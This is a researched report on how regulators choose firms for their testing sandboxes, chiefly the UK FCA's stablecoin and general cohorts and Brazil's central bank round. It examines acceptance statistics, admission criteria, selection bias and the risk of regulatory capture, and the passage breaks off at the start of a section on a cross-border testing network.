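# Selection bias and regulatory capture in regulator-run AI testing programs

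## Regulatory sandboxes, selection and capture explained

A regulatory sandbox is a program in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, often with guidance or relief from some rules. Financial regulators set up the first ones in the 2010s, and governments have since extended the idea to energy, transport, health and artificial intelligence (AI). Places are limited, so officials choose which firms to admit, and what they learn from those firms can shape the rules for other firms.

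The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, recently completed this sequence for stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers try to keep their value level with a currency such as the pound. According to the stablecoins page of its *Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA received 20 applications between November 2025 and January 2026 and chose four firms, including the banking app Revolut. It listed "Influence policy" among the benefits of taking part. The FCA published its final rules for crypto firms on 30 June 2026, according to *FCA publishes final rules for the new UK cryptoasset regime* (2026), a notice from AIMA, an investment managers' trade body. In its policy statement on stablecoins, the FCA wrote that it had drawn on responses to a public consultation and on lessons from the four firms, which had by then been testing for at most six months. The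 new regime becomes mandatory on 25 October 2027 and will bind UK issuers whether or not they took part in the sandbox.

None of this is improper on its face, and a regulator that tests a draft rule on real firms will probably write a better one. But an outsider may fairly ask why the FCA chose those four firms, whether other issuers would have had the same experience, and whether months of joint work left officials too ready to accept the firms' views. Each question needs its own evidence, though critics of sandboxes often treat them as one.

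### What the firm gets and what the regulator learns

The FCA warns in its *Regulatory Sandbox* overview that the program is "not regulatory exempt". A firm still needs authorisation before it carries out a regulated activity, but it can get restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test and has entry requirements scaled to that test. The FCA has also assigned each firm a case officer, who helps to design the test and brings in specialists from elsewhere in the organisation.

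The other tools range from light to heavy. Officials can point a firm to existing guidance, or give an "informal steer", an early opinion that the firm follows at its own risk. They can explain in writing how they interpret a rule for a particular test. They can also waive or modify FCA rules, but not national or international law. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the feasibility report that launched the idea, states that a waiver is lawful only if the rule would be unduly burdensome or miss its purpose, and if relaxing it would not harm the FCA's objectives. Finally, the FCA can issue a "no enforcement action" letter, promising not to discipline the firm over the test. The promise ends with the test and does not affect customers' legal claims.

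A place in a sandbox is plausibly worth money. In its 2015 report, the FCA cited estimates that regulatory uncertainty in medical technology and drug development lengthened the time to market by about a third and cut company valuations by about 15%. It is unclear whether those figures apply to finance, but they explain why a firm might want a regulator's attention early and why it matters who gets it.

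The regulator sees products before they reach a mass market. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes passing insights from tests to the staff who supervise firms and write policy. Some of those insights were hard to get without observing tests. Officials saw banks refuse accounts to several sandbox firms, apparently as a blanket policy towards certain kinds of business. They also saw one firm send pounds to South Africa through a digital currency in under an hour, and learned from such tests how far price swings and thin trading limited the method. The aim was more direct with the stablecoin firms, whose tests the FCA said would help it assess its proposed policy "in a live environment".

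### Application, selection, testing and exit

Descriptions of sandboxes often divide them into three phases. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, reports a scheme of pre-testing, testing and post-testing. It helps to split pre-testing in two, because firms decide whether to apply and officials decide whom to admit. Either decision can skew the group of firms admitted.

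**Application.** The FCA used to admit firms only in cohorts, groups that apply in the same round. It now accepts applications year-round, as King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*, but still runs special cohorts on themes such as stablecoins. A firm describes its product, its testing plan and how it meets the five conditions on the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* page: being in scope, genuine innovation, consumer benefit, readiness and need for support. Applying is voluntary, and self-selection, the part of selection that comes from firms deciding whether to apply, is probably strong, since the FCA reported in *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) that around 70% of sandbox applications came from firms no more than two years old.

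**Selection.** The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* guide describes a two-stage process. The sandbox team first decides, within two to three weeks, whether an application deserves full assessment. Applications that fail this screening get no detailed feedback. A panel of senior decision makers considers the rest, usually over another 8 to 12 weeks. Applicants cannot appeal. Admission is discretionary, meaning that officials decide case by case under broad criteria instead of admitting every firm that meets fixed conditions. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether a budgeting app is "genuinely innovative". Discretion also has a practical cause. In the International Bar Association's *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, Ebner, a partner at a Vienna law firm, attributes the small intakes to the staff time each project requires, and describes the result as "selection dynamics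 and queueing".

**Testing.** The firm and its case officer spend around four weeks preparing, and the test normally lasts about six months, with a limited number of consumers. Test lengths vary more in AI sandboxes; the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* gives a range of three months to two years. The firm and the regulator agree on safeguards for each test. For example, when firms tested automated financial advice in the FCA's first cohorts, qualified advisers usually checked the software's output, so the tests measured the software combined with human review.

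**Exit.** A firm in the FCA sandbox writes a final report on its results and lessons and submits it within three months of finishing. If the firm holds restricted authorisation, it can apply to have the restrictions removed. An exit report records what a firm tested and what resulted, but sandboxes differ in who writes and reads it. In AI sandboxes, the supervising body often compiles its own report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and may share it only within government. Outsiders then have little chance of checking how a test influenced a rule.

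### Origin, spread and the difference from an innovation hub

The sandbox grew out of the Innovation Hub, an advice service the FCA opened in 2014 to help firms with new products navigate the rules. The UK Treasury then asked the FCA to study whether firms could also test such products in a "safe space", and the FCA reported its findings in November 2015. The sandbox opened to applications in June 2016.

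Other countries quickly copied the UK's sandbox. The World Bank's *Four years and counting* reports 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries by 2020, more than half of them created in 2018 and 2019. Law professor Hilary Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of the first decade, likewise cites a figure of over 50 countries that followed the UK. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) reports 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries by July 2026, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. However, *Bridging governance and growth*, the Datasphere Initiative's announcement of the same study, lists only 46 of the AI sandboxes as regulatory. The others mainly offer technical testing and infrastructure, or mix the two.

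The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another's. The original deadline was August 2026, but according to the law firm CMS, an amendment has moved it to 2 August 2027. Spain's sandbox began hosting 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025. Marcelin reports that by December the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish compliance guidelines, so here too a few participants informed advice for many. Outside Europe, *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* (2025) covers programs in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, where sandboxes build knowledge in the absence of AI regulation. If the participants in these programs are unrepresentative, the first rules may be skewed as well. The newest programs are narrow. For example, the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*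 (2026) announced the UK medicines regulator's sandbox for digital mental health technologies in November 2026.

Many regulators also run innovation hubs, which are easy to confuse with sandboxes. A hub gives firms advice but does not supervise live tests or offer relief from rules. The FCA's present version, Innovation Pathways, is for firms that are not ready to test but need help understanding the regime. Regulators can learn a lot from conversations in a hub, as Allen stresses, but a hub produces no trial results that anyone could mistake for proof of safety. Hubs still involve contact between officials and firms, so any worry about influence applies to them too.

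### Three complaints that can come apart

Admission is unfair when officials prefer one applicant to another for reasons unrelated to the program's criteria, such as a personal connection. This harms the firms that are not admitted.

Selection bias is the error that arises when the firms studied differ systematically from the firms about which someone draws a conclusion. Firms' self-selection can cause it, and so can officials' choice of firms, even when that choice is sensible. If a panel admits only well-prepared firms, for example, its findings may not apply to less prepared ones. Selection bias can also arise among customers. In its 2015 report, the FCA warned that if tests required informed consent, cautious consumers might opt out and distort the outcome. A difference between participants and non-participants biases the results only if it is related to what the test measures.

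The third complaint, capture, concerns what the regulator does afterwards. An invented case shows how each problem can arise without the others. Suppose a regulator opens a sandbox with ten places for software that gives debt advice. Across the market, such software gives bad advice to 6 customers in 100.

In one version, forty firms apply for ten places, and officials give the places to firms run by former colleagues. Every product on the market uses the same underlying software, so the officials find 6 bad outcomes in 100, as they would have with any other ten firms. They base a rule on that result. They have treated the thirty rejected applicants unfairly, but the evidence is good and the rule serves the public.

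Suppose instead that the regulator draws the ten firms by lot and their products differ. No applicant can complain of favouritism, but only careful firms applied, and the test finds 2 bad outcomes in 100. Honest officials conclude that the software is safer than it is and write a rule that is too loose for the market. Testing ten times as many customers of the same ten firms would measure the figure of 2 more precisely but leave the gap of 4 unchanged.

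Finally, suppose that every firm in the market applies, a random draw selects ten typical firms, and the test correctly measures an error rate of 6 in 100. Over the year, the officials hear about those errors almost entirely from the people who built the software. Although the selection was fair and the evidence accurate, they adopt the industry's view that the errors are early problems that will pass. They permanently drop a requirement for human checks, even though the results plainly supported keeping it.

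Selection bias and capture therefore need different remedies. A lottery among applicants removes favouritism but does nothing about firms that never applied. Even a perfectly representative sample is of no use if officials have stopped examining it critically. The two problems may well reinforce each other, since a regulator that admits its friends will also hear mostly from them, but that claim needs its own evidence.

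### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by the industry's own influence. Allen defines it more briefly as regulators putting the industry's interests above the public's, but warns that this is a simplification. She notes that some causes are "openly venal" and others more subtle.

In material capture, an official favours a firm for personal gain, such as a bribe or the prospect of a well-paid job there later. In cognitive capture, officials adopt the industry's view because the industry supplies most of their information. This involves no corruption, and they may sincerely believe they are serving the public. Technical complexity makes cognitive capture more likely, since officials who cannot judge a product themselves have to rely on those who can. Because a change of outlook,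 unlike a payment or a job move, mostly leaves no record, cognitive capture is both the more plausible worry about sandboxes and the harder one to establish.

Friendly relations between a regulator and a firm do not establish capture. Sandboxes are meant to involve close contact, which can lead to tougher terms. One firm in the FCA's early cohorts offered home movers a guaranteed sale within 90 days, or else an interest-free loan for 95% of the property's value. After working closely with the firm, officials made it hold more capital than the regulations required, in case the sales fell through. Counting the meetings would not have shown whether officials had imposed this requirement or approved the product without scrutiny.

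A firm getting a rule change it asked for is not enough to show capture either. Some rules serve no purpose for a new product, and regulators run tests partly to find them. The stablecoin firms had an open invitation to influence policy, much like anyone who answers a public consultation. To show capture, a critic would need to identify a decision that outlasted the test, argue that the evidence available at the time weighed against it, and trace it to the industry's influence rather than to, for instance, a minister's demand for growth. It would help to know whether the regulator treats sandbox firms more leniently than outside firms that commit the same breach, or keeps a concession after the results have gone against it.

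## Who applies to the UK sandbox and who is admitted

The FCA received 629 applications to its sandbox between its opening in 2016 and the end of 2023, and accepted 172 (27%), according to *10 Year Anniversary*, the FCA's review of its innovation services. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials chose those 172 fairly, because the admission criteria leave a lot to officials' judgment and the FCA publishes far more about the firms it accepts than about those it rejects.

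### What the criteria leave to judgement

An applicant must meet all five of the FCA's criteria. One of them, being in scope, is mostly a matter of fact, because the firm must target the UK market and the activity must be one that the FCA regulates or that regulated firms use. The other four leave much more room for judgment.

Under its "genuine innovation" criterion, the FCA looks for products with few or no comparable examples on the market. Its application guide also counts it in a firm's favour if the FCA's own experts believe the proposal is innovative, or if the proposal relates to a theme on which the FCA is focusing. A link to a current theme is not evidence of novelty, so this last indicator lets policy priorities influence what looks like a technical test. The standard has also changed over time. In one of its first seven cohorts, the FCA accepted Zilch, which lets shoppers spread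 a purchase over six weeks in interest-free instalments. The FCA now lists "buy now, pay later" among the conventional models that applicants should avoid unless they can show clear differentiation. Both positions may be right, since the model is no longer new, but the criteria do not specify when an idea stops being innovative.

Officials have to judge consumer benefit before the test that would supply the evidence, so they estimate whether a product is likely to give customers a better deal. Under the guide, serving neglected groups counts in a firm's favor, and targeting customers who already have good options counts against it.

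The criteria for need and readiness favour different firms. A firm has a weaker case for needing support if it has significant compliance staff, or a dedicated FCA supervisor who could answer its question. In principle, this favours small outsiders over banks. Readiness favours firms with money, because the guide's criteria include whether an applicant can fund both the authorisation process and the whole test, whether it has enough staff, and whether its partners have signed up. A firm therefore has to know the rules well enough to write a credible plan while still needing support. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*, a news report on a survey of participants, advised applicants in its headline to hire a legal and compliance team first. The FCA publishes no weights or scores for these criteria, so the panel decides how to balance them.

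Most declined applications fail at least one of these open-ended criteria. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, 59% of the applications it declined in 2025/26 failed on need for support and 58% on genuine innovation, so at least 17% failed on both. The FCA also gives priority to firms that can apply for authorisation within three months, which again helps better-prepared applicants.

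### How many firms get in

The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, has the fullest set of counts. The acceptance rates in the last column are calculated from those counts.

| Cohort or period | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (July 2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (January 2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
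| Cohort 3 (June 2017) | 61 | 18 | 30% |
| Cohort 4 (July 2018) | 69 | 29 | 42% |
| Cohort 5 (April 2019) | 99 | 29 | 29% |
| Cohort 6 (July 2020) | 68 | 22 | 32% |
| Cohort 7 (June 2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| After cohort 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

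Over the seven cohorts, the FCA accepted 166 of 501 applications, almost exactly a third. Adding up the later rows could count some applications twice, because the calendar year 2023 and the financial year 2023/24 share nine months. Some applications in those rows were also still awaiting a decision when the FCA took its figures. If 20 of the 142 applications in 2025/26 were pending, for example, the acceptance rate among decided cases would be 11% instead of 10%.

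The row showing 2 acceptances from 77 applications is probably wrong. The FCA warns that some entries are balancing figures, calculated by subtracting one published total from another. It got the 2 by subtracting the seven cohorts' 166 acceptances from a total of 168 at the end of 2022. But this row is incompatible with two other counts. The law firm Burges Salmon reported 13 acceptances from the first 48 applications after August 2021, and Financial Planning Today later reported 20 from 94.

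The error may come from how the totals count firms that passed selection but were not ready to test. After cohort 4, FF News reported 89 accepted firms from 276 applications, while the cohort rows add up to 102. The difference of 13 matches the number of such firms in the first two cohorts. In cohort 1, the FCA named 18 of 24 accepted firms and deferred the other six to the next round, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*. In cohort 2, 31 applications met the criteria but only 24 firms were ready, according to Central Banking's *FCA regulatory sandbox success paves way for new firms to enter*. If the total of 168 also leaves out those 13, the FCA accepted about 15 of the 77 later applications, or roughly a fifth. The sandbox did become more selective after 2021, but it did not come close to ending admissions.

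Between 2023/24 and 2024/25, applications rose only from 43 to 52, but acceptances rose from 4 to 16. In 2025/26, applications nearly tripled and acceptances fell to 14. The FCA attributes the lower acceptance rate that year to the volume of applications and to its sending some firms to other services. A roughly fixed number of places would produce the same pattern, and a firm's chances would then depend partly on how many others applied that year. The FCA has not explained the earlier rise in acceptances, which could reflect better applications, more staff or a less strict admission standard.

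The stablecoin round may also show that firms have a better chance of admission when they fit a theme the FCA favours. The FCA accepted four of the 20 applicants for that cohort, all within 2025/26. If its annual figures include them, it accepted 10 of the other 122 applicants (8%), compared with 20% of the stablecoin applicants. The numbers are small, and the stablecoin applicants may have been stronger.

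### Accepted firms that never test

Acceptance does not guarantee a test. Of the 50 firms that the FCA counted as accepted in the first two cohorts, nine never tested, some because they could not secure agreements with partners. Later losses look much heavier. In its ten-year review, the FCA gives the share of accepted sandbox firms that went on to test in several fields:

- 67% in financial inclusion
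- 60% in regulatory technology, or tools that help firms comply with rules
- 44% in wholesale finance, which does not deal directly with retail customers
- 36% in retail lending
- 25% in fund tokenisation, which records shares in investment funds as digital tokens

These fields overlap, so their percentages can't be meaningfully averaged, and the FCA gives no figure for some large sectors such as payments. Some fields have had very few tests. Fund tokenisation firms made about 55 applications to the sandbox, of which the FCA accepted about 17, and about four firms tested. In wholesale finance, 44% of accepted firms tested, which amounts to 10 to 12 tests in almost eight years, depending on which of the FCA's two inconsistent totals for accepted firms is used.

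Other companies cause some of these losses. Banks' refusal to open accounts particularly affected payment firms and users of distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains), and some could not run their tests as planned. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. The FCA suggested that they act as intermediaries and find an established insurer to carry the risk. Banks and insurers therefore in effect make a second selection after officials make theirs, and a start-up may need the cooperation of a firm it hopes to compete with.

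The public list of participants does not reliably show which firms dropped out. The FCA states that every firm on the list is testing or has tested, and it said in its freedom-of-information reply that it adds firms only once testing begins. Yet the list includes TrustElevate, an age-verification firm that, according to the ten-year review, submitted a test plan and "never went on to test". Treating the list as a record of completed tests would therefore count at least one that never took place.

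### Location, size and repeat entry

The FCA's *Innovation Hub* (2023) reports that 65% of the firms accepted into the sandbox by the end of 2022 came from London. That figure alone doesn't show how officials choose, because it doesn't include how many applicants came from London. Suppose a regulator admits 20 firms, 14 of them from London. If 70 of 100 applicants were from London, it admitted 20% of the London firms and 20% of the rest. If only 50 were from London, it admitted 28% of the London firms and 12% of the rest. Only the second case would call for an explanation, and even then the London firms might have submitted better plans.

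The FCA has not published London's share of sandbox applicants, so it cannot be compared directly with London's share of accepted firms. A rougher comparison combines the sandbox with Innovation Pathways, the FCA's advice service. Across both services, London firms made 70% of applications in wholesale finance, about 60% in retail lending (based on a sample) and 50% in consumer investments, or 57% when weighted by the number of applications in each sector. They made up 65% of the 168 firms accepted into the sandbox and 54% of the 699 accepted into Innovation Pathways. Their combined share of accepted firms was 56%, so on this evidence officials did not favour London.

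The match does not rule out a preference within the sandbox, because the sandbox supplied only a fifth of the accepted firms. The applicant figures cover just over half of all applications and run a year later than those for accepted firms. The gap between 65% and 54% could arise without bias, because different sectors use the two services. Consumer investment firms, the least concentrated in London of the three sectors, sent only 10% of their applications to the sandbox.

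The FCA's claims of progress have the same problem. In 2017, the FCA reported a "marked increase" in firms from outside London, from 25% of those testing in cohort 1 to about 35% in cohort 2. That is a change from four or five firms to about eight, and without the applicants' locations it is unclear whether officials caused any of it. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports that London firms made up 49% of UK applicants to the two services in 2025, or about 45% of all applicants, but gives no matching figure for accepted firms.

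Most applicants and participants are small firms. In 2025, 87% of the firms applying to the two services were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The ten-year review describes most accepted wholesale firms the same way. It reports that incumbents (firms already established in the market) made up 6% of applicants in payments, 5% of those using AI and 4% of those in retail lending.

Large banks have taken part from the start. Cohort 1 included HSBC, with a money-management app built by a start-up, and Lloyds, with a project to improve service in its branches. Cohort 4 had five tests by large firms, which the FCA said was the most so far. Those firms included NatWest and 1825, an advice business owned by the insurer Standard Life. Barclays appears twice in the list for the first seven cohorts, along with Nationwide, Standard Chartered and the London Stock Exchange Group. Presumably, officials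 decided that these firms needed a sandbox even though they had compliance departments. The FCA has argued that taking part speeds up large firms' internal approval of new products, but that is a different need from a start-up's.

Without a count of the large firms the FCA rejected, it is impossible to tell whether it favoured them in cohort 4. The cohort had five large-firm tests among 29 accepted firms, or 17%, while incumbents made up 4% to 6% of applicants. But 5% of the cohort's 69 applicants would be only three or four firms, fewer than the five tests. Either large firms applied in unusual numbers that year, or the FCA defines "large firm" and "incumbent" differently.

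Few firms return to the FCA's innovation services. In 2025, 90% of the firms using them were new, and the FCA (2026) gives 92% for this year. Six names appear twice in the list for the first seven cohorts: Barclays, BlockEx, Etherisc, Fractal, Nivaura and Nuggets. The FCA warns that earlier acceptance does not guarantee another place, but it does not publish how the success rates of returning and new applicants compare.

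Nivaura, which automated the issuing of bonds and other securities, had the longest involvement in the sandbox, spanning four consecutive cohorts. It was the first company of its kind to test there. It took part in cohorts 1 and 2 through its own applications, and in cohorts 3 and 4 as a testing partner on other firms' applications. One of the partner tests, by the fundraising platform 20|30, also involved the London Stock Exchange Group. Nivaura's familiarity with the FCA may have made it a valuable partner, or few other companies may have had working technology of this type; the public record does not show which.

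### Why firms apply, and why some stay away

Officials can choose only among the firms that apply. Fahy (2022), in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, studied why firms do so. She used LinkedIn and the UK company register to list 520 UK fintech firms, invited all of them to an interview, and found more contacts through the people she met. She received 36 questionnaires and interviewed 21 senior managers, reaching 52 different firms in all. Fifteen interviewees came from current or former sandbox firms, and six came from firms that had sought a licence by the ordinary route.

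In the interviews, 13 of the 21 managers mentioned speed and legal safety, the most common motives. Ten wanted to improve their firm's reputation. One participant called a place on the FCA's published list "absolutely gold for a start-up". Several hoped to reassure cautious banks or investors, and a couple had applied under pressure from them. Admission was especially attractive to firms whose products needed no authorisation, since they had no other way to show a regulator's involvement. Economists call this benefit a certification effect, because investors or customers treat admission as a sign of quality. Respondents insisted that everyone knew the FCA was not endorsing them, but they plainly expected to gain from the association. Under the FCA's application guide, a request for endorsement counts against a firm, so applicants with this motive have good reason to give a different one.

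Fahy mainly argues that these motives depend on what firms think of the regulator. She borrowed a framework from Daniel Carpenter, who studied how the US Food and Drug Administration's reputation affected drug companies. It separates beliefs about whether an agency gets results, means well, follows fair procedures and has technical expertise. The FCA's reputation for fair procedure made taking part in its sandbox a valuable credential. Its reputation for openness to new ideas persuaded firms that they could share details of their business without officials shutting them down. Doubts about its expertise put some firms off. One manager who had not taken part thought his company was so far ahead of the FCA technically that joining would be "a step backward".

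The few interviewees in Fahy's study who thought the FCA was insincere about innovation were also less willing to apply, which suggests that firms sort themselves by attitude before any official sees an application. One of these interviewees said his cynicism had weakened his motivation to follow FCA rules. If he is typical, the sandbox misses some of the firms a supervisor would most want to observe. But he is one person, and Fahy did not check how any firm behaved.

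Fahy's results are mildly reassuring about capture. No interviewee said their firm wanted to join in order to shape regulation in its own interest, and only three mentioned improving their relationship with the FCA. Fahy acknowledges that firms may be reluctant to admit to lobbying. The questionnaire, which people completed without an interviewer present, gives that worry some support. Six of 36 respondents named influence as a motive, the same number that named speed and convenience.

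The sample overrepresents former participants and underrepresents large companies, and managers who dislike the regulator may have ignored the invitation. The questions were also about what firms would do in future, which may differ from what they end up doing. Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance found similar motives, including market credibility, in their own survey, but they asked only current and past participants.

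### What the FCA does not publish about rejected firms

The FCA promises applicants confidentiality, so it does not name the firms it rejects. It also does not publish aggregate figures on their size, location or age, or on how many were already authorised. It gives its reasons for refusal only as percentages for a whole year, so outsiders cannot check whether officials applied the "genuine innovation" test more strictly to start-ups than to banks. It does not report how many rejected firms applied again or launched their product without the sandbox.

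Even the number of rejections is uncertain. The FCA combines refusals and withdrawals when it describes applications from distributed-ledger firms, and it sends some applicants to other services. According to the ten-year review, Green Growth, an app for environmentally friendly investments, applied to the sandbox and got a place in Innovation Pathways instead. Yet the FCA lists Green Growth Investments among its sandbox firms.

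The FCA already holds much of the missing information. In its application form, it asks for a firm's head office, number of employees, sector, existing authorisations and, optionally, its senior leaders' backgrounds. The FCA could compare applicants with accepted firms on each of these without naming anyone. The comparison would still omit personal or professional ties to FCA staff, because the questions in the application guide do not cover them.

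## Whether connected and established firms are favoured

The UK figures neither show favouritism nor rule it out, so this section also considers why officials might prefer some firms and looks at sandboxes elsewhere. Favouritism could benefit established firms or connected ones. A connected firm has ties to the officials who choose, for example because it employs their former colleagues. Large banks are often both, but a start-up run by a former regulator is connected without being established. The mix of banks and start-ups in a sandbox is therefore not enough to tell whether connections matter.

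### How admission can become a privilege

Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, worry about the firms left outside a sandbox, whereas most critics worry about consumers. They note that a sandbox has to offer firms something, such as a quick limited licence or a waived rule, or none would apply. But that benefit lowers costs only for the firms that get in. In their example, Firm A receives a limited licence to test a product while Firm B has to spend time and money on a full one. By the time B is ready to launch, A has customers and a recognised brand. The paradox of the title is that the relief that makes the sandbox worth joining also puts A's rivals at a disadvantage.

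Participants can gain other advantages, including the certification effect that Fahy's interviewees hoped for. When officials answer a participant's legal questions in private, they are in effect giving it free legal advice. Enforcement staff may come to think of sandbox firms as the "good" ones and treat outsiders more harshly for the same conduct. Knight and Mitchell expect these benefits to compound, because a firm can use the money and standing it gains from one to obtain the next.

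Knight and Mitchell also argue that a firm inside the sandbox would want officials to admit as few others as possible, because a privilege is worth more when fewer firms share it. Officials with broad discretion could do so, and might also keep places scarce for their own benefit, since applicants will offer more for a scarce place. Knight and Mitchell draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and use it to keep competitors out. Firms would therefore have reason to court whoever controls admission. Knight and Mitchell claim only that this could happen, and acknowledge that the data were too limited to show whether it was happening.

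The claim that selective programs give participants an advantage is much stronger than the claim that they favour established firms. Almost any selective program gives its participants a cost advantage, even if it picks them by lottery. But that advantage need not go to established firms. In Knight and Mitchell's own example, the disadvantaged Firm B is the incumbent. They also point out that a strict novelty requirement favours the first firm with an idea over a close follower, which could help a newcomer as easily as a bank.

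The second half also assumes that a place is worth the effort of courting officials and that officials respond to being courted. A short test with a limited number of customers is of modest value to a large bank, though it may matter a lot to a start-up whose investors are waiting. It's also unclear how a firm inside the sandbox would keep others out. Firms usually leave within a year or so, and their opinions of later applicants matter only if officials ask for them or hear them informally.

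### The case that sandboxes help outsiders

A defender of sandboxes could reply that Knight and Mitchell should compare a market that has a sandbox with one that doesn't, rather than admitted firms with rejected ones. Without a sandbox, access to regulators is far from equal. A large bank has in-house lawyers, regular contact with its supervisors and a trade association that lobbies for it, while a new firm typically has none of these. On this view, a sandbox gives outsiders some of the access that established firms already have.

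Knight and Mitchell note that a firm outside the sandbox would have to hire a law firm to get comparable guidance, and would still lack the certainty of hearing the answer from the regulator. Free guidance changes little for a bank that already pays such lawyers, but it could determine whether a start-up launches its product. The FCA's need-for-support criterion follows similar reasoning.

Both sides can be right, because a sandbox may narrow the gap between start-ups and banks while opening a new one between the start-ups it admits and those it turns away. But defending sandboxes as a way to narrow the first gap depends on outsiders getting the places. If established firms take most of them, the regulator is giving free advice to companies that could pay for it.

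Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, an editorial for a journal issue on AI sandboxes, argues for a rule that bars major technology companies and limits participation by other well-resourced firms. She hopes that sandboxes can revive competition in markets dominated by a few global companies, which is unlikely if those same companies use them. Under such a rule, however, officials would learn less about the products most people use. The rule's effect would also depend on which firms are admitted now, which varies a lot between countries.

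### Brazil's central bank

Brazil's central bank received 52 projects for its first sandbox round in early 2021 and authorised seven, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão Sandbox Regulatório* (2022), its management report on the round. Three of the seven came from large companies:

- Itaucard, part of the banking group Itaú Unibanco, wanted to let customers buy on credit through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system.
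- J.P. Morgan, the US bank, proposed a blockchain system for instant currency exchange between authorised institutions.
- Mercado Pago, the payments arm of the e-commerce company Mercado Libre, wanted its customers to be able to deposit cash at partner shops.

The other four were less prominent. Himov planned loans for older homeowners, secured on their property and repaid in one sum at the end. Iupi planned temporary accounts that would release money once agreed conditions were met. Inco and a project called OTC each proposed a blockchain platform for trading bank credit notes, a form of loan contract. The official list of admitted firms, Banco Central do Brasil's *Comunicação nº 003, de 25 de novembro de 2021* (2021), names SEP instead of OTC, presumably because the project and its company had different names. The central bank had already authorised Inco as a peer-to-peer lender, so even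 a small participant could already be known to the regulator.

Large companies therefore took three of the seven places, or 43%. The central bank doesn't name the rejected applicants or describe their size, so outsiders can't compare the success rates of large and small firms. Large companies would have succeeded at the average rate if they had submitted about 22 of the 52 projects. That seems like a lot for a sandbox meant partly to increase competition, but it is possible. With only seven places, one more or fewer for a large company would also change these figures considerably.

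The reasons for rejection suggest a more ordinary explanation than favouritism. The central bank's lawyers found that five projects involving cryptoassets lay outside its powers. According to the report's summary, a committee of department heads then eliminated 24 because they were not innovative or did not need relief from the central bank's rules. The committee's meeting records suggest the reasons were more mixed, with 18 projects failing the registration criteria, five falling outside the bank's powers and one arriving late. The committee examined the remaining 23 more closely and disqualified 16, for reasons including missing documents and inadequate arrangements against money laundering. At one meeting, it removed six of the 13 projects that specialists had checked for compliance with the money-laundering rules.

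A bank must already have systems against money laundering, while a start-up may have to build them in order to apply. Officials can therefore apply a sensible requirement for such systems impartially and still admit a disproportionate number of established firms. This advantage comes from the firms' capacity rather than their connections, and removing it would mean either helping small firms to comply or accepting more risk of crime.

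The central bank's report also doesn't rule out the possibility that applicants influenced decisions. Officials held about 20 meetings with applicant companies, but the report doesn't name the companies or describe the discussions. At least eight rejected applicants appealed, and the report records no successful appeal. The committee heard appeals against its own decisions, although the bank's board was formally the reviewing body. The lack of recorded successes could mean that the original decisions were sound or that the committee was reluctant to overturn itself.

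### The claims about concentration and capture in Brazil

In a case study of this sandbox in Ruschemeier's issue, Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin examined 28 briefing notes from the committee's meetings. They conclude that the program disproportionately favoured well-capitalised incumbents and could deepen concentration in a market where four institutions held 57.8% of lending in 2023. They also warn that officials' reliance on firms' own assessments could lead to regulatory capture.

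The evidence for the first claim, that incumbents are favoured, is thin. Costa dos Anjos and Leurquin cite *O sandbox regulatório como instrumento de incentivo à inovação no Brasil* (Vieira, Campos and colleagues, 2024), which compares the rules, objectives and timetables of three Brazilian sandboxes but reports no finding about incumbents. Three of the seven firms on the list are large companies, which gives the claim some support, but showing that officials preferred them would require the list of applicants.

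Costa dos Anjos and Leurquin mostly describe how capture could happen. The committee discussed whether some projects might distort the market, but the case study does not identify a decision that officials made in a firm's favour against the evidence. Its most suggestive detail is that some projects received extensions until December 2024, although the original rules required the round to end by December 2023. A longer stay would add to the advantage that Knight and Mitchell describe, but the projects' late start is a possible innocent explanation for the extensions. In July 2022, seven months after the round began, the committee found that none of the projects was operating yet.

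That delay also weakens the case that admission gave firms a head start, at least in the first months. Mercado Pago, for example, had permission to test a way of taking cash deposits that the ordinary rules did not allow, but was still adapting its technology to the money-laundering requirements. Inco and OTC had similar plans, so neither had the idea to itself. Admission may still have impressed investors before any tests began, but the central bank does not report whether it did.

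Admission rates varied widely even within Brazil. Vieira and colleagues report that the securities regulator approved four of 34 proposals in its first round, while the insurance regulator selected 11 of 14. In its second round, the insurance regulator offered ten places but selected 21 projects. This makes it less likely that officials wanted to keep the privilege scarce, which is what Knight and Mitchell fear. Staff time and the type of product probably matter more than any wish to ration favours.

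### Two tests from 38 applications

The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), an international group of financial regulators, tried to let firms test in several countries at once. Applicants had to satisfy several regulators and often needed local partners, so established firms should have done well if they dominate wherever entry is demanding.

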